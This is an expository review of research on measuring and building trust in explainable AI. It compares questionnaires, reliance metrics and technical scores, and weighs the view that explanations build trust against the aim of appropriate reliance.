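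Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the most common trust questionnaire in AI research in 2000. They designed it for automation in general, with seven statements about trust and five about distrust. Scharowski and colleagues tested whether it works for AI by showing 1,485 people videos of chatbots and self-driving cars, some performing well and others badly. The good chatbot answered simple questions correctly, and the bad one claimed that the sky is brown. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and the gap for the cars was nearly as wide. The questionnaire therefore detects large differences in quality, but this test gives little evidence about whether it would detect a much subtler change, such as adding a bar chart to a system that already works.

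Scharowski and colleagues also found that trust and distrust were not simple opposites. The two sets of answers had a correlation of −0.70, whereas Jian and colleagues had found about −0.95 and concluded that a single score was enough. Many researchers still reverse the distrust answers and average all twelve. Someone who rates every statement 6 then scores 4.3, and someone who rates every statement 2 scores 3.7. These scores are close, even though the first person has strong reasons both for and against the system and the second has hardly any view of it. Scharowski and colleagues recommend two separate scores, though they acknowledge that people sometimes misread negative statements, which could produce the same pattern.

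Researchers often alter the questionnaires too. By one estimate that Scharowski and colleagues cite, more than half of publications change the wording, and few check that the new version still measures the same thing. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) used a German version of a trust scale, adapted the statements to its study, and lost one of the eleven to a technical error. The lost statement, "The explanation provides security", is about the explanation, not the AI system. Other researchers write their own questions. Nine of the 31 trust studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed did so, and five of those nine had participants rate a single statement like "I trust the system's recommendation".

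If two groups answer the same questions, a questionnaire can show that one reports more trust than the other, but not whether the system deserves that trust or whether anyone would act on it.

### Observed behaviour

In a typical experiment on reliance, the participant gives a first answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switches to the AI's answer.

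Suppose a loan officer judges 20 applications before seeing the model's advice, and her answers match the model's on 14 of them. After seeing the advice, she switches to the model's answer on three of the other six. Her agreement rate is then 17 out of 20, or 85%, and her switching rate is three out of six, or 50%. The agreement rate makes her look heavily reliant on the model, but she already agreed with it on 70% of the applications before seeing its advice.

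If the answers are numbers, researchers can measure how far the advice moved someone:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 40%, the model says 60%, and she settles on 50%, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice and 1 means she adopted it completely. The measure breaks down when the first estimate is close to the advice. Had she started at 59% and finished at 62%, the weight would be 3, and had she started at exactly 60% it would be undefined. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, prints the fraction upside down, which would make the weight in the first example 2.)

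None of these measures accounts for whether the advice was right. A weight of 0.5 may be sensible if the officer and the model judge equally well, but far too high if the model is poor. The measures are also weak evidence of trust, because the officer might follow the model just to finish sooner.

The procedure is somewhat artificial. Switching and weight of advice both require participants to answer before they see the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected this first answer. A sepsis alert may reach a doctor before she has formed any view of the patient. Committing to an answer first might make her more independent of the AI than she would be on the ward.

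### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

Visser and colleagues found several studies in which people's reported trust did not match their behaviour. One reason is that some people find it hard to judge their own attitudes. Another is that people's reliance on a machine depends on how they rate both it and themselves. Visser and colleagues cite 1994 research by Lee and Moray, in which operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than their own ability. For example, a trainee and a senior consultant could give a sepsis alert the same trust score, but only the trainee would follow it because the consultant trusts their own judgement more than the alert.

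People's stated trust in a system can also differ from their reliance on it when the stakes are high. Someone can tick "I am confident in the app" at no risk, but still hesitate when a patient's life depends on the advice. Timing matters too, because participants usually rate the whole system once, at the end, but decide about its advice case by case. A doctor who trusts an alert in general may still have good reasons to override it three times in a morning. Raees and Papangelis also point out that people may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, so they don't have to rely on it against their own judgement.

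Raees and Papangelis reviewed how researchers define and measure appropriate reliance. They searched two databases for experiments published since 2018, found 729 results and kept 22. Ten used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional definition, which depends only on whether the final decision followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. Another ten used a definition that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which leaves out cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start. For example, it would leave out a doctor who diagnosed sepsis before a correct alert arrived, because her decision doesn't show that she can tell good alerts from bad ones. The remaining two studies looked at whether the AI's influence made the decision better or worse.

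The measures varied even more than the definitions. Sixteen studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance, and eight reported underreliance (rejecting correct advice). Ten reported how often people with a wrong initial answer changed it to the AI's correct one. Eight reported agreement rates, eight reported switching rates, and only one reported weight of advice. Nine asked participants about trust, five of them using an established questionnaire on trust in automation. Raees and Papangelis conclude that the field has no agreed measure, and that ratings of trust or confidence do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

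Raees and Papangelis define overreliance in two ways. The text of their paper defines it as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in the appendix counts only cases where someone abandoned a correct answer. Suppose a model gives a loan officer wrong advice on ten loans. She has independently made the same mistake on four of them, and on a fifth she gives up a correct answer to follow the model. That makes five cases of overreliance under the definition in the text, but only one under the formula. The wider literature is probably even less consistent, since their review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

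### Interviews and observation

Interviews can uncover reasons that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. In the interviews about the Epic sepsis module, for example, most of the clinicians did not know that it explained its score. A trust questionnaire would probably have missed this, and an experiment would have hidden it because the experimenter would have shown everyone the explanation.

Researchers can also ask people to think aloud while they work, which may reveal that they skip or misread the explanation. Watching a hospital ward over several weeks could show whether doctors open the explanation when busy and what they do when it conflicts with a colleague's opinion.

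These methods are poorly suited to measuring how much an explanation changes trust. There is usually no comparison group, the samples are small, and clinicians who agree to an interview may be unusually keen on the system or annoyed by it. What interviewees say about their own attitudes may also differ from what they do, as with questionnaires.

The reviews rely little on interview studies. Only one of the 31 trust studies in Rong and colleagues' review used an interview to measure trust. Raees and Papangelis required quantitative measures, which rules out studies based purely on interviews. This requirement makes sense for reviewers who want to compare effects, but it excludes much of the evidence about working professionals.

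### Technical scores

Many developers evaluate explanations by calculation alone. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) sorted these calculations by twelve properties that a good explanation might have. These include correctness (their name for faithfulness), compactness (the explanation is short), continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations) and coherence (the explanation fits what people already know).

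A common test of correctness is to delete features from the input in order of their supposed importance and see how the model's output changes. For the refused loan applicant, the bar chart showed existing debt as the main reason. If an analyst replaces her debt with a typical value and the score hardly moves, the chart is probably wrong about the model. The analyst can repeat this with other features and compare the results with those from deleting features in random order. Another test is to scramble the model's internal settings and generate the explanation again. An explanation that stays the same can't depend on what the model learned. Passing this test doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, because an inaccurate one may change too.

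An explanation can score highly on coherence without being correct. Developers often measure coherence by comparing an explanation with what an expert would expect, such as whether a heatmap highlights the part of an X-ray that a radiologist would examine. But if a model has learned nonsense from flawed data, a faithful explanation of it will look unreasonable, so rewarding explanations for looking reasonable could favour one that hides the fault. According to Nauta and colleagues, coherence is one of the two properties that researchers evaluate most often.

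One argument for leaving users out of some tests is that people tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so a user study may give a low score to a method that accurately explains a strange model. Automated scores are also inexpensive, repeatable and fast enough to compare thousands of variations. However, Rong and colleagues note that there is no guarantee that these scores reflect what people prefer. Nauta and colleagues describe a classification of evaluation methods by Doshi-Velez and Kim, who consider automated scores most suitable once user studies have confirmed that people can interpret the kind of model being explained.

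A technical score can help establish whether an explanation is worth believing, but it doesn't measure whether people believe or understand it.

### How many papers test explanations on people

Most papers that propose an explanation method never test it on people, but estimates of how many do vary widely. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced a method at twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 22% included a user study, and this share stayed at around a fifth over the years. Only 23% of those user studies, or about 16 of the 312 papers, involved experts in the relevant field. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked convincing.

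Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found that 0.7% of papers on explainable AI had tested an explanation on people. They started with 18,254 papers from Scopus, a large database of academic publications, and narrowed these to 253 by searching for terms that suggested human involvement. They then read the 253 papers and found 128 that had run such a test.

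The two teams based their percentages on different sets of papers. Nauta and colleagues read every paper in their sample, kept only those that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method, and calculated their percentages from the ones that introduced one. Suh and colleagues used every paper, apart from reviews, that mentioned explainable AI or a similar term in its title or abstract. Their total includes papers that only apply an existing method, for example to a scientific dataset, and might not need a user study.

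Their second search was also very narrow. It covered only titles and abstracts, and required a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Neither "user study" nor "participants" qualified. Suh and colleagues did not read the roughly 18,000 papers without a match, so they counted any user studies among them as absent. There must have been many, because Rong and colleagues' 97 papers with user studies came from only nine conferences, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 128 for the whole field over a decade.

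The 0.7% figure is therefore best read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues argue that even if it were too low by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would include a test on people. For new methods at leading conferences, a fifth is the better estimate, and the share across all papers on explainable AI is probably in between.

Tests on people do not necessarily measure trust, and some of the existing ones are very weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Suh and colleagues describe evaluations that only asked people whether something was explainable, yes or no, or that compared a new explanation with one that contained grammatical errors.

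### Typical study settings

The usual study is an online experiment in which members of the public spend a few minutes with a real or simulated AI system. This is a reasonable way to study how people respond to explanations in general, but it is much less informative about how a doctor responds to them when deciding whether to start treatment.

Participants in online studies have little at stake. Those who watched Scharowski and colleagues' videos earned £1.50 each for about eleven minutes, and a wrong answer harms nobody. Raees and Papangelis cite experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) suggesting that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when the right answer matters more to them. Online studies might therefore exaggerate how readily a doctor would accept a bad recommendation. They also lack the time pressure and legal responsibility of a hospital, which could make a doctor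 more or less likely to accept one.

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay participants, with an average of about 309 people per study. Some tasks suited laypeople, such as judging hotel reviews, but two studies had online workers choose drug prescriptions. Visser and colleagues cite research in which novices over-relied on a system because they could not spot its errors, while experts used its explanations to adjust their view of it. A finding that explanations cause overreliance among laypeople may therefore not apply to specialists. Studies of specialists, however, can have too few participants to detect any but a very large effect. Rong and colleagues mention two such studies, one with 14 medical professionals and one with five radiologists.

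Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated AI, where the researchers decide in advance what the system will recommend, how often it will be wrong, and what explanation will appear. This lets them test how people react to errors that a good system would rarely make. But an explanation written by a researcher may be clearer and more accurate than anything SHAP would produce for a real patient. Even if it raises trust, a hospital's software might not.

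Most studies also consist of a single session, so they capture first impressions. Clinicians form their view of an alert over months, as they learn which warnings are false. The trust scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI* assumes that participants have considerable experience with the system, which people don't have after ten minutes of use. They might be impressed by an explanation on the first day but ignore it by the hundredth alert, or they might find it useful only once they have learned to read it.

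Field studies could address many of these problems, but there are few of them, and overreliance is hard to measure in them. To measure it, researchers need cases in which they know the AI is wrong. They can plant errors in an online experiment, but they can't give doctors false advice about real patients. In a hospital they have to wait for the system to make mistakes, and it may take weeks to find out which recommendations were wrong.

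## The view that explanations build trust

Many researchers believe that people will trust an AI system more if they get an explanation of it, and treat this as one of the main reasons to work on explanations at all. They start from a practical problem. A hospital could buy an accurate sepsis alert and save nobody with it, because its doctors see an unexplained number and ignore it. The argument that explanations would solve this problem has four steps:

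1. People hesitate to depend on a system they cannot understand.
2. An explanation helps them understand it.
3. People who understand a system trust it more.
4. People will not use a system, however good, until they trust it.

The argument is most persuasive when the system is good and the explanation is clear. Suppose the alert fires for a patient who looks well, and the screen shows that his lactate has doubled since the morning. The doctor can check the result, recognise a warning sign she would have acted on herself, and start treatment. *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability* (Kästner, Langer and colleagues, 2021) describes similar reasoning, in which people have a reason to trust a system if they understand better how it produces its outputs and the explanation fits their idea of how to make a good decision.

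### Who holds the view

The technical surveys, including Adadi and Berrada's, took this view, and many engineers still hold it. According to *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), which covers complex software in general, systems need to explain their behaviour to secure trust and understanding. Daly, Stumpf and Teso list reinforcing trust among the aims of explanation in *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a 2025 research seminar.

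*Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) applies the idea to physical devices, using a model borrowed from Langer and colleagues and from Hoffman and colleagues. In that model, an explanation gives people information that improves their understanding, which then helps with a further goal such as safety or finding faults. Reaching that goal therefore depends on whether people understand the explanation.

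*Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) makes the stronger claim that, for systems in power grids, cars and medical equipment, understanding how a system works builds trust more effectively than watching it, accepting a formal proof or taking an expert's word. The clinicians who worked with the TREWS sepsis system and talked about watching it over many patients might disagree.

The view also has supporters outside engineering. Morandini, Fraboni and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Nexus between Explainability of AI Systems and User's Trust*, reviewed 13 studies and concluded that clear explanations strengthen trust. They add that too little trust can lead people to disengage from a system. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, defend the view philosophically, using medical AI as their example. They take trusting something to mean relying on it without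 monitoring it. On this account, an explanation fosters trust if it gives a doctor good reason to believe the system is trustworthy and helps lead her to rely on it without monitoring it. This is stricter than the usual version of the view, because an explanation that reassured her without giving her good reason for that belief would not count.

### The explainability-trust hypothesis

Kästner and colleagues, a team of philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists, named this view the explainability-trust hypothesis, which holds that "explainability is a suitable means for facilitating trust in a stakeholder". They illustrated how common it was with 17 quotations from other publications. Twelve connect explanations with trust with little or no qualification. The other five are hedged with words like "could" or refer to "appropriate" trust.

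Kästner and colleagues cite some experiments in which explanations increased trust and several in which they made no difference or reduced it. In one of the experiments with negative results, reported in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), Papenmeier and colleagues showed people a program that identified offensive social media posts, sometimes with words highlighted as the most decisive. The highlighting never raised people's reported trust. It lowered trust in a version that was 97% accurate and made no difference to trust in one that was 3% accurate. For a version that was 76% accurate, only unfaithful highlighting lowered trust significantly.

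Some of the other negative evidence is less direct. Kästner and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, in which an explanation did not make healthcare workers see automated scheduling decisions as more or less just. Perceived justice and trust often go together, but someone can think a decision is just and still not want to depend on the system that made it.

Kästner and colleagues suggest three reasons why an explanation might not raise trust: someone may already trust the system completely, the explanation may reveal a fault, or it may be too technical to understand or to use in judging the system. An explanation that reveals a fault is the most awkward case for the view, because it improves understanding and trust falls as a result.

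They conclude that some explanations may well raise trust in some conditions, but that nobody should assume the hypothesis holds in general. (They also suggested a meta-analysis, which Atf and Lewis have since published.) Their wording makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a "suitable means" need not work every time. A supporter could accept all the negative results and still hold it. But such a weak hypothesis gives a hospital little reason to expect that adding a SHAP chart to its sepsis alert will increase trust.

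### Evidence for each step

The claim that people hesitate to depend on what they cannot understand rests mostly on intuition. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, asks how we can trust a system when we cannot understand how it makes decisions. That is a good question about whether trust would be justified, but people may trust such a system anyway. Kästner and colleagues cite research in which some people trusted automated systems highly from the start.

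Researchers have often tested whether explanations improve understanding. Rong and colleagues found that people usually felt they understood more, but tests of their actual understanding gave mixed results. One possible reason is that people don't read the explanations carefully. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an online study in which many participants spent little time on them.

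The evidence that understanding raises trust is largely correlational. In one of the studies that Morandini and colleagues reviewed, Branley-Bell and colleagues (2020) asked 70 people how well they understood a system for diagnosing breast cancer and how much they trusted it. People who reported better understanding also tended to report more trust. Understanding may have built trust, but some people may also give high ratings whatever the question.

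Experiments with a comparison group are more informative, and they do not all support the view. Leichtmann and colleagues (2022) had 410 people use an AI that identified mushrooms, and those who saw explanations trusted it less. Morandini and colleagues interpret this as explanations preventing excessive trust. In another study they reviewed, Druce and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw explanations of a game-playing AI trusted it more, but these people had also received 15 minutes of training that the other group had not. The 13 studies support the view less strongly than Morandini and colleagues' conclusion suggests.

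There is also some doubt about whether people need to trust a system before they will use it. According to *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI* (2022), researchers widely consider trust critical for adoption. But when Ochmann and colleagues (2020) tested an AI job recommender on 120 people, trust did not affect whether they accepted it.

### Three recent experiments

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested the link between understanding and trust most directly. They showed 128 online participants seven charts made with explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME, on subjects including credit risk and heart attacks. Everyone saw each chart both alone and with a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol on how to read it. Participants rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that they understood the model and that they trusted its prediction. With the text, the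 average rating rose from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust.

Truss and colleagues then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the extra trust came through understanding:

indirect effect = a × b = 0.351 × 0.682 ≈ 0.239

Here a is the average increase in understanding when the text was present, and b is how much trust rose for each extra point of understanding. The total increase in trust was 0.255, and understanding accounts for about 94% of it. The remaining 0.016 could easily be due to chance.

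This is what the argument predicts, but it does not establish that understanding caused the trust. Truss and colleagues controlled who saw the text and when, but not how well anyone understood the model. Each participant gave both ratings at about the same time, so a participant who was impressed by the text might have raised both. Truss and colleagues also did not test whether participants understood the model, and they acknowledge that a logical-sounding text might have given participants only an illusion of understanding. Participants spent just 5% longer on the pages with the text, a difference that could also be due to chance, so some may not have read it closely.

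The text also gave participants reasons to trust the system that did not depend on understanding how it works. Truss and colleagues had instructed the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy and to finish with the benefits for users. The text about faulty circuit boards, for example, mentioned that heatmaps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. And because participants always saw a chart, the experiment measured the effect of adding text to an explanation, not the effect of explaining an unexplained system.

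Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, did include a version without explanations. They asked 34 people with programming experience to accept or reject nine real changes to a collection of Python programs, with advice from the language model GPT-4o. Each participant used three versions of the system, each for three changes. The first gave only a recommendation to accept or reject. The second added a list of review comments, averaging about 320 words. The third also highlighted code and included detailed notes on how that code had affected the recommendation.

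| What participants saw | Average trust (1 to 5) | Decisions that matched the AI's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 68 of 102 (67%) |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 91 of 102 (89%) |
| Recommendation, comments and notes on the code | 3.99 | 79 of 102 (77%) |

People trusted the fullest version more than the bare recommendation. The other two differences in trust were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People followed the advice most often when they saw only the comments, although the gap between the two explained versions could be due to chance. The gap may have arisen because the notes gave people more to disagree with. One participant noticed that the AI's argument contradicted its recommendation and went against the recommendation. Because of a programming error, some code changes appeared with certain versions more often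 than they should have, so the code itself may explain part of the differences.

Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, measured performance as well as trust. They asked 213 people to adjust an imaginary egg-cooking machine to produce a perfect soft-boiled egg, starting from settings that an optimisation program had recommended. Participants cooked three eggs with no explanation, then three with an explanation of which settings to change, given as a chart, a set of rules or a short text. They succeeded with 29% of the eggs they cooked without an explanation and 54% of those they cooked with one. Their average trust score rose from 58.6 to 61.2 on a scale from 19 to 95, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The three formats worked about equally well.

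Practice may account for some of this improvement, because the eggs without explanations always came first. The rules and texts also included ranges for the settings, such as an egg temperature between 32 and 34 °C, so participants got better advice as well as a reason for it. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that success may have made people more confident. If so, participants may have trusted the program more because their eggs came out right rather than because they understood it.

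### Whether the trust was deserved

The main objection to this evidence is that it shows that trust rose, but not that the increase was justified. Truss and colleagues' participants saw the same predictions with and without the text, so the models were no more trustworthy when people trusted them more. Gao and colleagues' system always gave the right recommendation, judged by what the project had decided, and Chakraborty and colleagues made sure their explanations were accurate. None of the three experiments could show whether explanations would also make people trust a bad system.

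Kästner and colleagues describe two ways trust can be mistaken. A judge might trust a racist system for assessing defendants (unwarranted trust), or an elderly driver might refuse to trust a very reliable navigation system (failed trust). An explanation that simply made people more trusting would help the driver but make the judge's mistake worse.

They therefore recommend that designers prioritize trustworthiness, which is easier for designers to control than trust. They call a system trustworthy to someone if it works properly and that person would be justified in believing that it does. A new cancer-detection system could be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it but not to an oncologist who knows nothing about how it works. An accurate explanation could give the oncologist that justification, even if it did not change how much she trusted the system.

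In *AI Trust*, De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023) had 215 people play a game in which an AI advised them on which mushrooms to eat. One version of the AI was 96% accurate, and the other was 60% accurate because the researchers had trained it on data with many false labels. Explanations raised trust only in certain conditions, and accuracy affected trust more than explanations did, which suggests people paid attention to how well the AI performed. But explanations seemed to make people rely on the AI too much when good performance was not guaranteed.

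Supporters of explanations can reply that people also do harm by ignoring good systems. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that rejecting correct advice can damage performance even more than accepting wrong advice. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the AI was always right, so participants made a mistake every time they went against it. They went against it 34 times out of 102 when they saw only the recommendation, but only 11 times when they also saw the comments. Such comments could save lives if they had the same effect on doctors using a very accurate sepsis alert.

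The reply is weaker for a system like TREWS, which gives many false alerts. Persuading doctors to follow more of its alerts would also lead them to treat more patients who did not have sepsis. Gao and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with some flawed recommendations, which would show whether explanations help people spot the flaws or persuade them to accept bad advice too.

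## The view that the aim should be appropriate reliance

Many researchers argue that an explanation succeeds when it helps people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, whether or not it increases their trust. More trust is not an improvement if people accept bad advice as readily as good advice. Lee and See made this case for automation in general. For explainable AI, the main statements are by Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, and by Visser and colleagues.

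This view has become more common. Visser and colleagues published a survey of user studies in 2023 and a journal version in 2025. Peters, a joint first author of the survey, reports in *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that only half of the surveyed papers from before 2024 aimed for appropriate trust rather than simply more trust, while all but one of those from 2024 did. However, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) found that 75% of articles on appropriate trust in AI did not define the term.

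### Two explanations compared

Suppose a bank's model recommends approving or refusing 100 loans and is right about 80 of them. The table shows what a loan officer does with its advice with no explanation and with each of two kinds of explanation.

| | Right advice followed | Right advice overridden | Wrong advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Agreement with the model | Correct decisions |
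|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Explanation A | 78 | 2 | 18 | 2 | 96 | 80 |
| Explanation B | 76 | 4 | 6 | 14 | 82 | 90 |

With only two options, overriding wrong advice always gives a correct decision. If the officer follows R right recommendations and W wrong ones, then

agreement = R + W

correct decisions = R + (20 − W)

Following wrong advice increases agreement but reduces the number of correct decisions. With Explanation A, the officer follows right advice eight more times and wrong advice eight more times, so agreement rises by 16 but the number of correct decisions stays the same. With Explanation B, the officer follows right advice six more times and wrong advice four fewer times, so agreement rises by only two but the officer makes ten more correct decisions.

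A researcher who measured trust would probably prefer explanation A, because someone who agrees with a model 96% of the time is likely to say she trusts it. A researcher who measured decisions would prefer B. With A, the officer gets 80 decisions right, the same number she would get by copying the model every time. A also makes her worse at telling good advice from bad. It raises the share of right advice she follows from 87.5% to 97.5%, but it raises the share of wrong advice she follows from 50% to 90%.

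### Warranted trust and distrust

Jacovi and colleagues start from the idea that people trust a system to do something in particular, which they call a contract. The contract might be that the bank's model predicts repayment accurately, or that it does not discriminate by race. The officer trusts the model to fulfill a contract if she believes it can and accepts the risk that it won't. She distrusts it if she believes it can't and refuses the risk. Someone with no opinion about the model neither trusts nor distrusts it.

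On this account, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A researcher could test this by changing how well the system keeps to the contract and seeing whether people's trust changes too. Suppose the officer trusts the model because the software looks polished. Polished software and accurate models often go together, since both cost money, but making the model less accurate would not change how the software looks or how much she trusts the model. Her trust is therefore unwarranted even if the model is excellent. It would also be fragile, because she would trust the model just as much if a recession made its predictions useless.

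Jacovi and colleagues use these definitions to restate what explanations are for. An explanation can increase people's trust in a trustworthy system, increase their distrust of an untrustworthy one, or make a system more trustworthy. They give the example of a model that is right only half the time but is right more often about some kinds of case than others. The bank's model might be right about 90% of employees and 10% of business owners, with equal numbers of each. An explanation that revealed this pattern would let the officer rely on the model for employees, even though its overall accuracy was 50%.

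They also propose measuring people's trust in a model, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. Experiments that compare accurate and inaccurate models, such as de Brito Duarte and colleagues' mushroom game, come close to this. The method can underestimate warranted trust, though, because someone who trusts a model on the basis of published trials has a good reason to trust it but won't notice if a researcher secretly makes it worse.

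A less demanding test is whether people trust better models more than worse ones. The online study in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* used this test, on the grounds that verifying an exact match between trust and trustworthiness is "practically unattainable".

### Actual and perceived trustworthiness

Visser and colleagues use a distinction by Schlicker and Langer (2021) to explain why users' trust in a system may not match its trustworthiness. A system's actual trustworthiness includes what it can do, what its developers wanted it to do, and how carefully they built and tested it. Users can't observe this directly, partly because nobody can test a model on every case it might be used on. They have to form an impression, called the system's perceived trustworthiness, from cues, which are any observable information that gives some insight into the system, such as an explanation,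 an accuracy figure or a past mistake.

The impression is accurate only if the cue is a good guide to the system's quality and the user interprets it correctly. For example, a faithful chart might show that the bank's model gave great weight to an applicant's postcode. This is a useful warning that the model may discriminate, but the officer might overlook it or think postcodes are harmless. A polished screen is easy to notice but gives little information about the model's quality.

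People also respond to worthless cues. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* (Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau, 2026) cites an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019) in which random heatmaps presented as explanations increased trust. Those heatmaps would count as a success in a study that measured only trust.

### The survey of user studies

Visser and colleagues' survey has this problem too. The preprint lists results from 53 papers, 11 of which measured both what people reported and what they did. The counts below come from adding up its entries.

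| Measure | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 23 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Behaviour | 11 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

Visser and colleagues conclude that explanations mostly have a moderately positive effect on trust, though many results are mixed or inconclusive. Their list of studies is a weak basis for that conclusion because it is a vote count, and because some of the experimenters changed something other than the explanation, such as the model's accuracy or how human the system seemed.

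A positive effect in this list can be undesirable. One positive entry is for Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), who studied how misleading explanations can manipulate people's trust. Another is for Eiband and colleagues (2019), who tested "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but contain no useful information. Visser and colleagues recorded their effect as "positive (but not fully desired)".

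They recommend the approach of Wang and Yin, who recorded whether the model was right each time someone followed or rejected its advice. In their 2022 study, showing people which features most influenced the model made them reject correct advice less often, but also accept wrong advice slightly more often. This resembles a mild form of explanation A.

### Trust and distrust as separate attitudes

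Visser and colleagues argue that reducing trust is a poor way to prevent overreliance. Someone who is less willing to depend on a system will reject some of its good advice along with the bad. To reject only the bad advice, she has to recognise reasons for doubting it. They suggest that distrust can make her watch for such reasons, if it is a separate attitude and not just a low level of trust.

The idea that someone can both trust and distrust the same thing comes from research on organisations by Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998). In their account, trust depends on whether a person expects a benefit, and distrust on whether she expects harm. A loan officer with high trust and high distrust would use an AI model every day but keep checking for the mistakes she thinks it makes. An officer with low trust and low distrust would expect little help or harm from it.

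Distrust can be useful. Visser and colleagues cite psychological experiments in which it made people more creative and improved their memory. In another experiment, people in a trusting frame of mind accepted more misinformation. But Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau cite a warning by Mayo (2024) that distrust can also encourage conspiracy beliefs and lead people to ignore correct information.

The evidence that trust and distrust are two separate attitudes is thin. Much of it comes from questionnaires, in which answers about trust and distrust do not mirror each other exactly. Visser and colleagues also cite studies of online banking and shopping that found the two to be distinct, but they acknowledge that empirical attempts to settle the question "remain scarce" and that much of the work repeats common-sense assumptions instead of testing them. Peters writes that he and his co-authors have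 not yet been able "to sufficiently back up the separation of trust and distrust" in their own experiments, though he thinks other researchers' analyses of questionnaires favour two attitudes over one.

One objection comes from Schoorman, Mayer and Davis (2007), whose earlier definition of trust is widely used. *Distrust in (X)AI* (Scharowski and Perrig, 2023) reports their argument that treating trust and distrust as separate adds little if the two are opposites. Schoorman et al. also complained that researchers had measured distrust simply by reversing questions about trust. If so, the negative wording alone might explain why answers to the two sets of questions differ.

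Some of the supporters' examples do not need two attitudes either. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, point out that it is reasonable to trust a system with the tasks it was trained for and distrust it with others. But someone can trust a friend to drive and distrust him with money, and a single scale for each task would describe this. Jacovi and colleagues' contracts would do the same for AI. The two-attitude model is needed only if people both trust and distrust a system on the same task, and even the officer who uses the system but checks its work might trust it moderately.

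The case for appropriate reliance does not depend on whether the officer has one attitude towards the model or two, because explanation B leads to better decisions than A in either case. It is still worth asking people about distrust. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) reports that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure and report it.

### Whether explanations help people spot wrong advice

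An explanation like B is harder to produce than to define, because describing how a model arrived at its advice does not show whether the advice is right. Jacovi and colleagues say that people can gain trust from a model's reasoning only if they understand what the model really did and already have some idea of what good reasoning would be. A layperson may follow every step of a small decision tree for an expert task and still not know whether the steps make sense.

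The officer meets both conditions when the chart shows that the model counted a debt the applicant has already repaid. She can see the mistake and override the refusal. But if the model uses the right facts and weights them slightly wrong, the chart may look reasonable. Raees and Papangelis add that a right recommendation can come with a wrong explanation, and the reverse. In such cases, an officer who judged the advice by its explanation would reject good advice or accept bad advice.

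Their review of experiments lists explanations based on features or examples, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, as having no effect on appropriate reliance. What they call deductive explanations did help, as did getting a second opinion and "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept the advice. Each of these findings rests on one to three studies, and most of the participants were laypeople. Experts might do better, although clinicians also have difficulty spotting wrong advice.

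Simply telling people to be sceptical does not seem to work. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments in which 131 people classified abstract shapes or judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Participants worked first alone and then with unexplained advice that they believed came from an AI. The accuracy of the advice started at 90%, fell in steps to 45%, and then returned to 90%. Half of the participants were told to be sceptical and check each piece of advice.

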